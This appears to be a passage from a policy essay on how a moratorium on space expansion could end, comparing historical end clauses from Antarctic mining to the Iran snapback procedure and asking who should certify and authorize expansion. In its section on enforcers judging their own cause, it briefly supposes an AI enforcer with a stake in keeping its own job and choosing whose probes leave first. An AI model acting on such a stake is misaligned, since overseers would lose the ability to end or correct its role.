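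The agreement entered into force on 25 June 2021. Under Article 13, it lasts for 16 years, until June 2037, and then continues for five years at a time unless a party objects. A party can object at the last meeting before a term ends, or in writing at least six months before the term ends.

The agreement renews by default, but it lapses if any one of the ten parties objects. If each party independently had a 5% chance of objecting, the agreement would have about a 60% chance of surviving its first renewal. A party that only wants to leave can instead withdraw on six months' notice without ending the agreement for the others.

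The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement is the closest of these cases to what advocates of an expansion moratorium want. The parties agreed before anyone had ships in the area or jobs to protect, which probably helps to explain why rivals were willing to sign. In Article 13, they also promised to arrange an effective transition to any new fisheries agreement. But the moratorium will be harder to maintain once the ice has retreated and someone has found fish worth catching. Nobody knows yet whether a party will object to extending it in 2037.

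Applying the objection rule to launches would be reckless unless a division of the resources was ready to replace the ban. A fleet that starts fishing in 2037 can go home in 2040 if the parties negotiate new limits, but launched spacecraft may be impossible to recall.

### Research pauses that ended

Two pauses on biological research ended fairly quickly. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The voluntary pause would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to contain them. Berg and his colleagues also called for an international meeting early the next year.

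That meeting took place at Asilomar in California in February 1975. After four days, the participants recommended that most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that a few kinds of experiment remain off limits. The pause had lasted seven months. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years.

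The scientists had agreed on how to proceed while they were still unsure whether the research was safe, and they could tighten or loosen the rules later. They also wanted to get back to work, and critics complained that they were making public policy in private. A meeting of people who hope to settle the galaxy might reach agreement just as fast, because they too would be eager to proceed.

The second pause began on 17 October 2014, when the White House suspended new federal funding for certain research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It was to last until the government had deliberated publicly and adopted a new policy. An advisory board reported in 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. That December, the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals, and the National Institutes of Health then lifted the pause on the 19th,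 after three years and two months.

As in 1975, the pause could end once rules were adopted. The government that imposed the pause could write those rules itself, without a three-quarters vote or another government's approval. This condition was unusually easy to meet. It was also weak, because the text did not specify how strict the new policy had to be.

In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind until officials had written a stricter policy.

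### Frozen claims in Antarctica

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlap. Most other countries recognise none of the seven claims. The Antarctic Treaty, which took effect in 1961, left all of this unresolved.

Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, a country that joins keeps any territorial claim it has already made, but other parties don't have to recognise it. While the treaty is in force, nothing a country does can support or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Building research stations therefore gains a country no legal title, which removes much of the reason to hurry. An expansion moratorium could likewise provide that no preparations or launches made during the ban can ever support a claim. This might discourage a party that wanted lawful ownership, but not one that expected to hold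 a galaxy by force.

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty has no end date. It has kept the peace over territorial claims for 65 years, but the claims remain. In 2004, Australia submitted data on the outer edge of its continental shelf that included the seabed off its Antarctic territory, then asked the UN's experts not to examine that part for the time being. A freeze lets states live with a dispute without resolving it, so whoever ends the freeze will still have to settle the original dispute.

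In 1977 the Antarctic Treaty's voting members urged everyone to refrain from mineral exploration while they worked out how to regulate it. In 1988 they finished a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions without settling who owned the land. In 1989 Australia and France refused to ratify it, and it could not take effect without them. Within two years, the parties had replaced the pause with a much stronger ban.

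### What happens to the mining ban in 2048

That ban is in the Environmental Protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, which the parties signed in Madrid in 1991. Article 7 prohibits all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. People often say that it expires in 2048. It doesn't. The Protocol took effect on 14 January 1998, and 2048 is when one particular way of changing it becomes available. Article 25 works as follows:

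1. The consultative parties, which are the treaty members with a vote, can amend the Protocol at any time if they all agree. This is already possible.
2. Once 50 years have passed, on 14 January 2048, any one consultative party can call a conference to review the Protocol. If nobody asks for one, nothing happens.
3. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all parties, as long as the majority includes three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. That means at least 20 of them.
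4. The amendment takes effect once three-quarters of the consultative parties have ratified it, including all of the original 26.
5. The ban on mining continues in any case unless binding rules are in force for deciding whether mining is acceptable and under what conditions. Any amendment to lift the ban at the conference must therefore contain such rules, and they must respect every country's position on the frozen claims.
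6. If an amendment has not taken effect within three years of its adoption, any party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol. It is free two years later.

The last step was a concession to the United States, which did not want to give other countries a permanent veto. Suppose the parties held a conference in 2048, the earliest year they could, and 22 of the original 26 voted for an amendment to allow mining. Any of the other four could then keep it from taking effect by refusing to ratify it. But in 2051 any party could give notice that it was withdrawing, and in 2053 it would no longer be bound by the Protocol's mining ban.

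A single country can't keep everyone in the Protocol forever, but seven of the 26 can. If seven opposed the amendment at the conference, it would fail there and no country would gain the right to withdraw.

Step 5 is the most useful part to copy because it keeps the ban from ending before other rules replace it, which is the danger of a fixed end date. The exit in step 6 would be much harder to adapt. If a country left the Protocol to mine coal, it would damage one part of Antarctica, and others could still negotiate with it. But leaving an expansion moratorium would let a country take galaxies that nobody owned yet, which would in effect end the ban for everyone. A fallback division would be a better response to a long deadlock than permission to leave.

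### Comparing the end clauses

| Ban | What was supposed to end it | If nobody acts | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California nuclear plants, 1976 | A finding that approved waste disposal exists | Continues | In force, with a study due in July 2027 |
| Commercial whaling, voted 1982 | Scientific review and a three-quarters vote | Continues | In force, but several countries whale outside it |
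| Indian Ocean whaling, 1979 | A fixed date, later a review | Lapsed under the 1989 text, now continues | In force with no date |
| Swiss genetically modified crops, 2005 | A five-year limit | Lapses | Extended five times, to the end of 2030 |
| Central Arctic fishing, in force 2021 | A 16-year limit, then any party's objection | Continues after 2037 | In its first term |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Better evaluation or containment | Depends on the volunteers | Ended after seven months |
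| US virus research funding, 2014 | A new policy | Continues | Ended in 2017, with a new suspension in 2025 |
| Antarctic claims, in force 1961 | No end date | Continues | Still frozen |
| Antarctic mining, in force 1998 | Unanimous amendment, or the review procedure from 2048, with binding mining rules | Continues | In force |

Both pauses that ended had a condition that the people in charge could meet by writing rules, and an influential group that was eager to resume. It's hard to tell which mattered more. The Swiss farming and California power plant bans suggest that opinion can matter more than how a ban is written. The Swiss ban lapses by default and California's continues by default, yet both remain in place, though a simple legislative majority could have ended either.

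Whaling is better evidence that the clause matters. In the 2005 vote, opponents of Japan's plan cast 29 of the 52 votes, or 56%, so they would have won under a simple-majority rule too. But if the ban had needed a three-quarters vote to continue, as a strict reauthorization clause might require, the same votes would have ended it. A year later, members voted 33 to 32 to adopt a declaration that called the moratorium no longer necessary. Those 33 votes could have lifted the moratorium under a simple-majority rule.

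The ban continued when members were almost evenly split because it stayed in force by default and the threshold for changing it was high. That may have been good for whales, but a treaty with the same rules could keep humanity in the solar system long after half the parties wanted to leave.

Nine cases are too few to establish this as a reliable rule, and the choice of cases affects the result. Bans that have lasted for decades attract attention, as do short ones that ended with a famous meeting, but many others have probably lapsed without anyone writing about them. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union ended the pause by resuming tests in 1961. A list with more examples like this would make moratoria look fragile.

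Most of these activities are also at least partly reversible. If a ban on a crop ends too soon, parliament can reimpose it. This may make politicians more willing to end a ban than they would be if a mistake were permanent, so people might keep an expansion moratorium longer than the record suggests.

The enforcers were weak too. Japan left the whaling convention, Norway never accepted the ban, and the scientists of 1974 had no power to punish anyone. This weakness undermined the bans, but it also kept unwilling parties from being trapped in them. If an AI enforcer could stop every launch, no party could opt out. Its moratorium would therefore hold much better than the one on whaling, but a badly written end clause would do much more harm.

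The record therefore gives us no better number than the guess of 1 in 10,000 a year. Even the oldest ban still in force, on new claims in Antarctica, has lasted only 65 years, which is very little evidence about a moratorium meant to last 1,000 years.

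## Who may declare the matter settled

An AI enforcer that could stop every launch would uphold a ban far more reliably than the whaling commission has, so it matters a great deal who can tell it to stop enforcing the ban. Ending the moratorium takes two powers. One is to certify that the end condition is met, for example that scientists understand the dangers well enough. The other is to authorize expansion by allowing launches to begin.

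The two powers call for different abilities. A panel of physicists can estimate the chance that anyone could trigger vacuum decay at 1 in 4,000, but their estimate doesn't determine whether people should accept that risk. Nuclear diplomacy already divides the work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, establishes what Iran has done, and the UN Security Council decides how to respond. Massoud (2026) reports in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* that the agency's board voted on 9 September 2026 to refer Iran to the Council for breaking its obligations.

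Requiring approval from both bodies also makes a premature launch less likely. Suppose expansion is still too dangerous, the certifier has a 10% chance of missing this, and the authorizer independently has a 50% chance of catching the mistake. They then approve a premature launch 5% of the time. But requiring both approvals also leads to more false refusals. If expansion is safe, but the certifier wrongly refuses 10% of the time and the authorizer independently does so 30% of the time, they approve it only 63% of the time. That seems a fair trade as long as they can try again after a refusal, because nobody can recall a probe.

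Plans for other moratoria sometimes leave both powers vague. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a global halt to frontier AI that would last until "the field achieves justified confidence" that work can safely resume. Taken literally, that means AI researchers would certify that it is safe to resume their own work, and many of them would be eager to resume it.

### Enforcers as judges in their own cause

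In 1606 the London College of Physicians fined Thomas Bonham for practising without its licence, and later jailed him. The College kept half of all such fines. Edward Coke, the judge who ruled for Bonham in 1610, objected that the College's officers were acting as judges, officials and interested parties at once.

An AI enforcer with the power to certify that claims are settled would be deciding whether its own job should continue. If it could authorize expansion, it could also choose whose probes left first. Designers might try to build an enforcer that doesn't care whether it stays in power, but other people would still need a way to check that the designers had succeeded.

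A state that polices the ban would have a more obvious interest in when it ends. Forethought's podcast episode on American launch dominance discusses whether the United States could use its lead to lock rivals out of space. A country in that position could keep the moratorium in place until its own probes were ready to launch, then declare that humanity had reflected enough to lift it.

All these powers could also end up with a single board by default. In an August 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill considers what would happen if one project built superintelligence. He writes that the most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board ultimate authority, even when the AI's constitution is unclear or somebody wants to change it. If that AI also stopped launches, the board would control enforcement and could both interpret and rewrite the end clause. To prevent this, other parties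 would have to insist on separate bodies while they still had the power to do so.

### What "consensus" and "legitimate authorities" leave open

Writers who propose a moratorium have said little about who should have the power to end it or to declare claims settled. In a 2025 Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse would permit missions beyond the solar system "only with a high degree of international consensus". In ordinary speech, consensus can mean that most governments agree, but in the UN's space committee it means that no member formally objects, so every member has a veto.

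The paper also mentions UN approval as a possible condition for claiming or using space resources, but two UN bodies could plausibly give it. In the Security Council, nine of the 15 members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto. In the General Assembly, important questions need a two-thirds majority of the members voting, and no member has a veto. The Assembly might therefore easily approve a mission that the United States or China disliked and kept vetoing in the Council.

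Forethought's nightwatchman essay does not specify which "legitimate authorities" would update the guardians' rules. It calls the question of who should vote, and how, important and refers readers to the supplement to *AI 2040* for more discussion.

A guardian can't act on the word "legitimate" alone. Suppose one near Andromeda receives two contradictory updates, each from a government that claims to be the rightful successor of the one that launched the probe. Getting an answer from Earth about which is genuine would take at least five million years, so the guardian must leave with a rule for choosing between them.

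### The states that signed

The parties to the moratorium have a claim to decide when it ends. They gave up the chance to launch, and the strongest parties could wreck any decision they hadn't agreed to. As a small group, they could also decide quickly.

But the United States and China would be deciding for everyone else, much as Spain and Portugal did in 1494. In Plan A, other countries are observers with little real voting power. Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. This explains how two governments could make a deal work without the others' consent, but not why the others should regard it as binding once they can build probes too.

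### A supermajority of all states

A vote of all states would give poorer countries a real say. *Influencing United Nations space governance* argues that the developed world is overrepresented in debates about space, and that the regions where most future people will be born need to be heard. It adds that including these regions would increase international support for proposals.

The main objection is that states are very unequal in size. If all 193 UN members voted, a two-thirds majority would be 129. The 129 smallest members, with less than a tenth of the world's people, could pass a decision, and the 65 smallest, with about 1%, could block one. Governments of small countries may also sell their votes. Critics have long accused Japan of using aid to win support in the whaling commission, and a party that hoped to gain several billion galaxies could afford much larger bribes.

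The European Union accounts for its members' unequal size by requiring many decisions to have the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of its population. If the world used the same population threshold, India and China, with about 35% of the world's people, would together have roughly enough weight to block a decision. But EU rules also require at least four members to block one, so they would need two allies.

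### A vote of all people

A global referendum would be the most direct evidence that humanity had agreed to something irreversible. It would also keep governments from trading away their citizens' interests in private.

Many of the voters, though, live under governments that control the press and count the ballots, so the result might show only what those governments wanted. Few voters would have time to study the evidence. A partial remedy is to choose people by lot and let them study the evidence for a year. The vote of a random sample of 10,000 would normally come within one percentage point of how the whole population would vote after the same preparation.

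Ireland used both a citizens' assembly and a referendum to decide on abortion. The assembly's 99 randomly chosen citizens heard from experts and campaigners, and in 2017 they recommended changing the constitution. The following year 66.4% of voters approved the change. A similar assembly could advise the public on whether a stated risk was worth taking, but it could not certify that the physics is safe.

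### An independent court or panel

Judges have to give reasons, a treaty can bar them from holding claims of their own, and they can apply an end condition as written even when a powerful party no longer likes it. A court or expert panel is therefore a strong candidate for certification, but a weaker one for authorization, since nobody elects judges to decide how much danger humanity should accept.

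Whoever controls appointments can also disable the court. The World Trade Organization's appeals body needs three members to hear a case, and it fell below that number in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. A government that loses a trade dispute can now stop the ruling from becoming final by appealing to a body that can't hear the appeal. An expansion treaty should therefore provide a way to fill vacancies even if one party tries to block the appointments.

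### AI advisers and arbiters

AI arbiters could examine far more evidence than human judges, and every party could test copies of them beforehand. AI might also make inspection easier. Forethought suggests that AI delegates could use secret information in a negotiation, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest. A country could likewise show an AI inspector the design of a secret launch system, and the inspector would report only whether the system broke the rules.

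An adviser everybody trusts can hold both powers without any formal authority. Astral Codex Ten says that if the AI systems in Plan A needed until 2100 to be sure they had solved everything before building superintelligence, people should give them until 2100. Humans might still sign the final order, but they'd be acting on a judgement they couldn't check. If one company had trained all the advisers, its choices about their values could decide the matter.

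People might also ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that once AI can argue persuasively for anything, some people will become more resistant to all arguments. An AI panel could then certify the condition correctly but fail to persuade voters. A safer arrangement would have a human panel certify the condition with AI's help, let rival AI systems examine the evidence, and leave authorization to a body that people already accept.

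### When a government signs for its people

Several of these procedures treat a government's vote as its people's consent. Critics of Plan A warned in 2026 that this could give autocracies a permanent share of the universe. If shares followed population, China would receive about 17%. One critic feared that a dictator could gain power over as many as 10^52 future people under a deal that nobody could undo.

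Universal rules against slavery and torture would help, but a regime can deny people any freedom to speak or choose their leaders without enslaving or torturing them. Giving shares to individuals would help more, as long as they could move away and take their shares with them, but an autocrat has little reason to sign a treaty on those terms.

Refusing to make a deal doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an autocracy has a 40% chance of winning a race for everything and would accept a guaranteed 20%. On average, the race leaves it with twice as much as the deal, so someone who thinks the harm is proportional to the number of galaxies under a dictator should prefer the deal. But someone who would give up almost anything for a universe without dictators might prefer the race, which seems to offer a 60% chance of one.

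That 60% assumes the other side stays democratic. MacAskill warns in Forethought's essay that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. Dividing the universe would at least allow several kinds of government.

The treaty could also make shares final between states without guaranteeing that any government stays in power. The enforcer would stop one state from seizing another's galaxies but would not protect rulers from their own people. This is better than guaranteeing every regime, though people may still be unable to remove a ruler who has a loyal AI police force. The parties would have to agree on limits to such forces before the shares became final.

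### People who do not exist yet

A common principle in democratic theory is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that who is affected depends on what people decide, so nobody can list the voters before the decision is made. He concluded that the principle should cover everyone any possible decision might affect, which could mean almost everybody.

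Expansion makes the problem of who gets a vote extreme. If possible people count, the inhabitants of billions of galaxies, who will exist only if probes leave, would outnumber everyone else, and they would presumably vote to launch if their lives would be good. If only people who will exist either way count, the settlers get no say in whether they ever live. Choosing who votes nearly decides the result, and that choice depends on the same disputes in population ethics that the long reflection is supposed to resolve.

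A guardian could speak for future people without voting on their behalf. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse five years later. Hungary appointed an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and downgraded the office in 2012. The people these officials represented could not object. A treaty could protect its guardian from dismissal and allow the guardian to delay a launch decision once, for perhaps ten years, so that new evidence could be examined. A permanent veto would let one official block expansion indefinitely on behalf of people whose wishes nobody knows.

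### Digital minds and copied voters

If some digital minds have interests, a vote without them could exclude most of the population. But giving each of them a vote might be worse. Forethought notes that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. A million digital beings that doubled in number every day would outnumber the 8.3 billion humans within two weeks.

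The same trick would work on any division that gave each person an equal share. There are several ways to prevent it, and all have costs:

- Only minds that existed on a set date, before anyone knew about the vote, could take part. This stops last-minute copying but also shuts out everyone born afterwards.
- All copies of one mind could share a vote. After 1,000 years of separate lives, though, a million descendants of one mind might have as little in common as a million strangers.
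- A copy could earn its own vote after 20 years of independent life. That would protect a decision made next year, but not one that a patient faction could see coming a century ahead.
- A group of N copies could have √N votes, so a million copies would get 1,000. If the group registered as 1,000 unrelated families of 1,000 copies each, it would get about 31,600, so officials would have to trace every mind's origins.

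For shares, a set date seems the best of these options, because parties could reserve a separate portion for minds created later. For votes, they could use a set date and periodically add minds that had lived independently, with a cap on how many of the added minds could descend from any one original.

Digital voters may also hold whatever opinions their makers wanted. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that companies could train AI systems to prefer servitude or deny that they are sentient, whether or not they are. A company that wanted to launch could similarly train a billion minds to want to settle other galaxies. One safeguard is to count humans and digital minds separately and require a majority of each, which would prevent either group from outvoting the other but give each a veto.

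### A say for everyone or a decision

Each additional body whose consent the treaty requires makes a decision less likely. Waiting until everyone has a proper say keeps the ban in force, which is not neutral because the ban affects the same people. The parties can reduce the conflict between hearing everyone and reaching a decision by separating the right to be heard from the right to block. Everyone could submit evidence and objections, which the certifier would have to answer in public, but only one or two bodies would vote.

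The parties could also seek very broad consent to the procedure itself, once, at the start. People who would never agree on when to launch might still agree on who should decide, just as rival teams can accept a referee before a match. This works better before anyone knows which side the procedure will favour. The original consent can't, in any deep moral sense, bind people born later, so they would need some way to amend the procedure.

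### Iraq and the veto on ending sanctions

The Security Council's sanctions on Iraq show what can happen when a veto holder can block the end of a measure. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq and set no end date. Under Resolution 687 of April 1991, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council had approved a compensation scheme and agreed that Iraq had given up its long-range missiles and its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

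UN inspectors and the IAEA gathered the evidence, but the Council had to agree that it was sufficient, and any permanent member could block that agreement. The lawyer David Caron (1993) called this power to stop the Council from ending a measure the "reverse veto".

American officials also wanted a different government in Baghdad, and in March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. By 1998 the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of material for nuclear weapons, and Russia wanted the Council to close the nuclear part of the case. The United States refused, and it never had to cast a formal veto because everyone knew that it could.

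Certification had problems too. Iraq hid weapons work from the inspectors for years, so there were good reasons to doubt its declarations. In 1999 newspapers revealed that American intelligence had used the inspection mission to spy on the Iraqi military, which gave Iraq an argument against letting inspectors return. The Council lifted the trade ban only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion removed the government. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991.

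So Iraq had met important parts of the condition 12 years before the sanctions ended. Inspectors could not prove this at the time, and proof might not have been enough, since one veto holder wanted something the resolution did not require.

### Iran and the reversed default

When the Council endorsed a nuclear deal with Iran in July 2015, its members tried to avoid a similar deadlock in the other direction. Western governments would lift the UN sanctions only if Russia and China could not block their return. Resolution 2231 therefore contained a procedure known as "snapback":

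1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it considers a serious breach by Iran.
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on whether to continue the relief from sanctions.
3. If it does not adopt a resolution to continue the relief, the old sanctions return automatically.

A permanent member could thus restore the sanctions by vetoing relief. The whole resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025 unless the sanctions had returned by then.

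The text did not settle who counted as a participant. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 but tried to use snapback to restore UN sanctions in August 2020, arguing that the Security Council resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed. The United States announced that the sanctions were back, and almost every other government ignored the announcement.

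France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, started the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief got four of the nine votes it needed (AP, 2025). China and Russia then proposed extending the deal and Resolution 2231 for six months. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for this proposal, nine members voted against it and two abstained (UN, 2025). Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reported that the sanctions would return on the evening of Saturday 27 September because this proposal had failed too.

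Russia did not accept that the procedure had ever begun. At the meeting on 19 September, its ambassador argued that the three European countries had skipped the deal's process for settling disputes and broken its terms themselves, UN News (2025) reported. If he was right, the sanctions never returned and Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October, but if the Europeans were right, the return of the sanctions cancelled the expiry. The resolution gave no court the job of settling this disagreement.

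A year later the Council was still arguing about this. Its panel of experts on the restored sanctions needed a new mandate by 26 September 2026. On 17 September, 11 members voted to extend it and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Russia also objected to holding the meeting because it considered the Council to have finished with the Iranian nuclear issue in October 2025. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, describes the vote as ending independent monitoring.

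The same veto therefore had different effects, depending on what would happen without a decision:

| Question before the Council | If members cannot agree |
|---|---|
| Whether to end the sanctions on Iraq | Sanctions continue |
| Whether to continue relief for Iran after a valid complaint | Sanctions return |
| Whether to keep the experts monitoring Iran | Monitoring ends |

Reversing the default stopped Russia and China from using a veto to keep the relief in place, as its drafters intended. But the dispute then moved to whether anyone had validly started the procedure.

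### What an end clause has to specify

A moratorium could use the reversed default. Once an independent panel certified that the end condition had been met, the ban would end after a year unless a majority of the parties voted to extend it. A few permanent opponents of expansion could not then keep the ban in force. If each of 20 parties had an independent 10% chance of opposing expansion, the chance that at least 11 would oppose it would be less than one in a million. However, the panel would become much more powerful, and parties would fight over who sat on it. If it wrongly certified that expansion was safe, a majority would have to notice and vote to extend the ban within a year.

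The disputes over Iraq and Iran suggest that the clause should answer at least these questions:

1. Who may ask for certification, and do they lose that right if they leave the treaty?
2. Who certifies, using what evidence and by what deadline? The certifier's mandate and funding should last automatically for as long as the ban does.
3. Who authorizes expansion, by what majority, and may they refuse for reasons that the treaty doesn't mention?
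4. What happens if the certifier approves and the authorizer does nothing?
5. Which court rules on whether everyone followed the procedure, how long does it have, and who fills its vacancies?
6. Is the ban in force while the court is deciding, and what happens if it never rules?

The ban should continue while the court hears the case, since a delayed probe can still leave later. That gives opponents of expansion a reason to keep suing, so the court needs a short deadline and the power to reject repeated claims. If it still fails to rule, the treaty could send the case to a second court named in advance. A final time limit could end the deadlock, but only if an agreed division is ready to take effect and a guardian is in place against the remaining dangers.

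The treaty must also specify whose ruling the enforcer obeys. Governments can tolerate two readings of the sanctions on Iran because each applies the reading it accepts. But if half the parties to a moratorium believed it had ended, some of them might launch probes, and an AI enforcer would have to stop them or let them go. If the treaty didn't specify whose ruling to obey, the people who programmed the enforcer would have made that choice for everyone.
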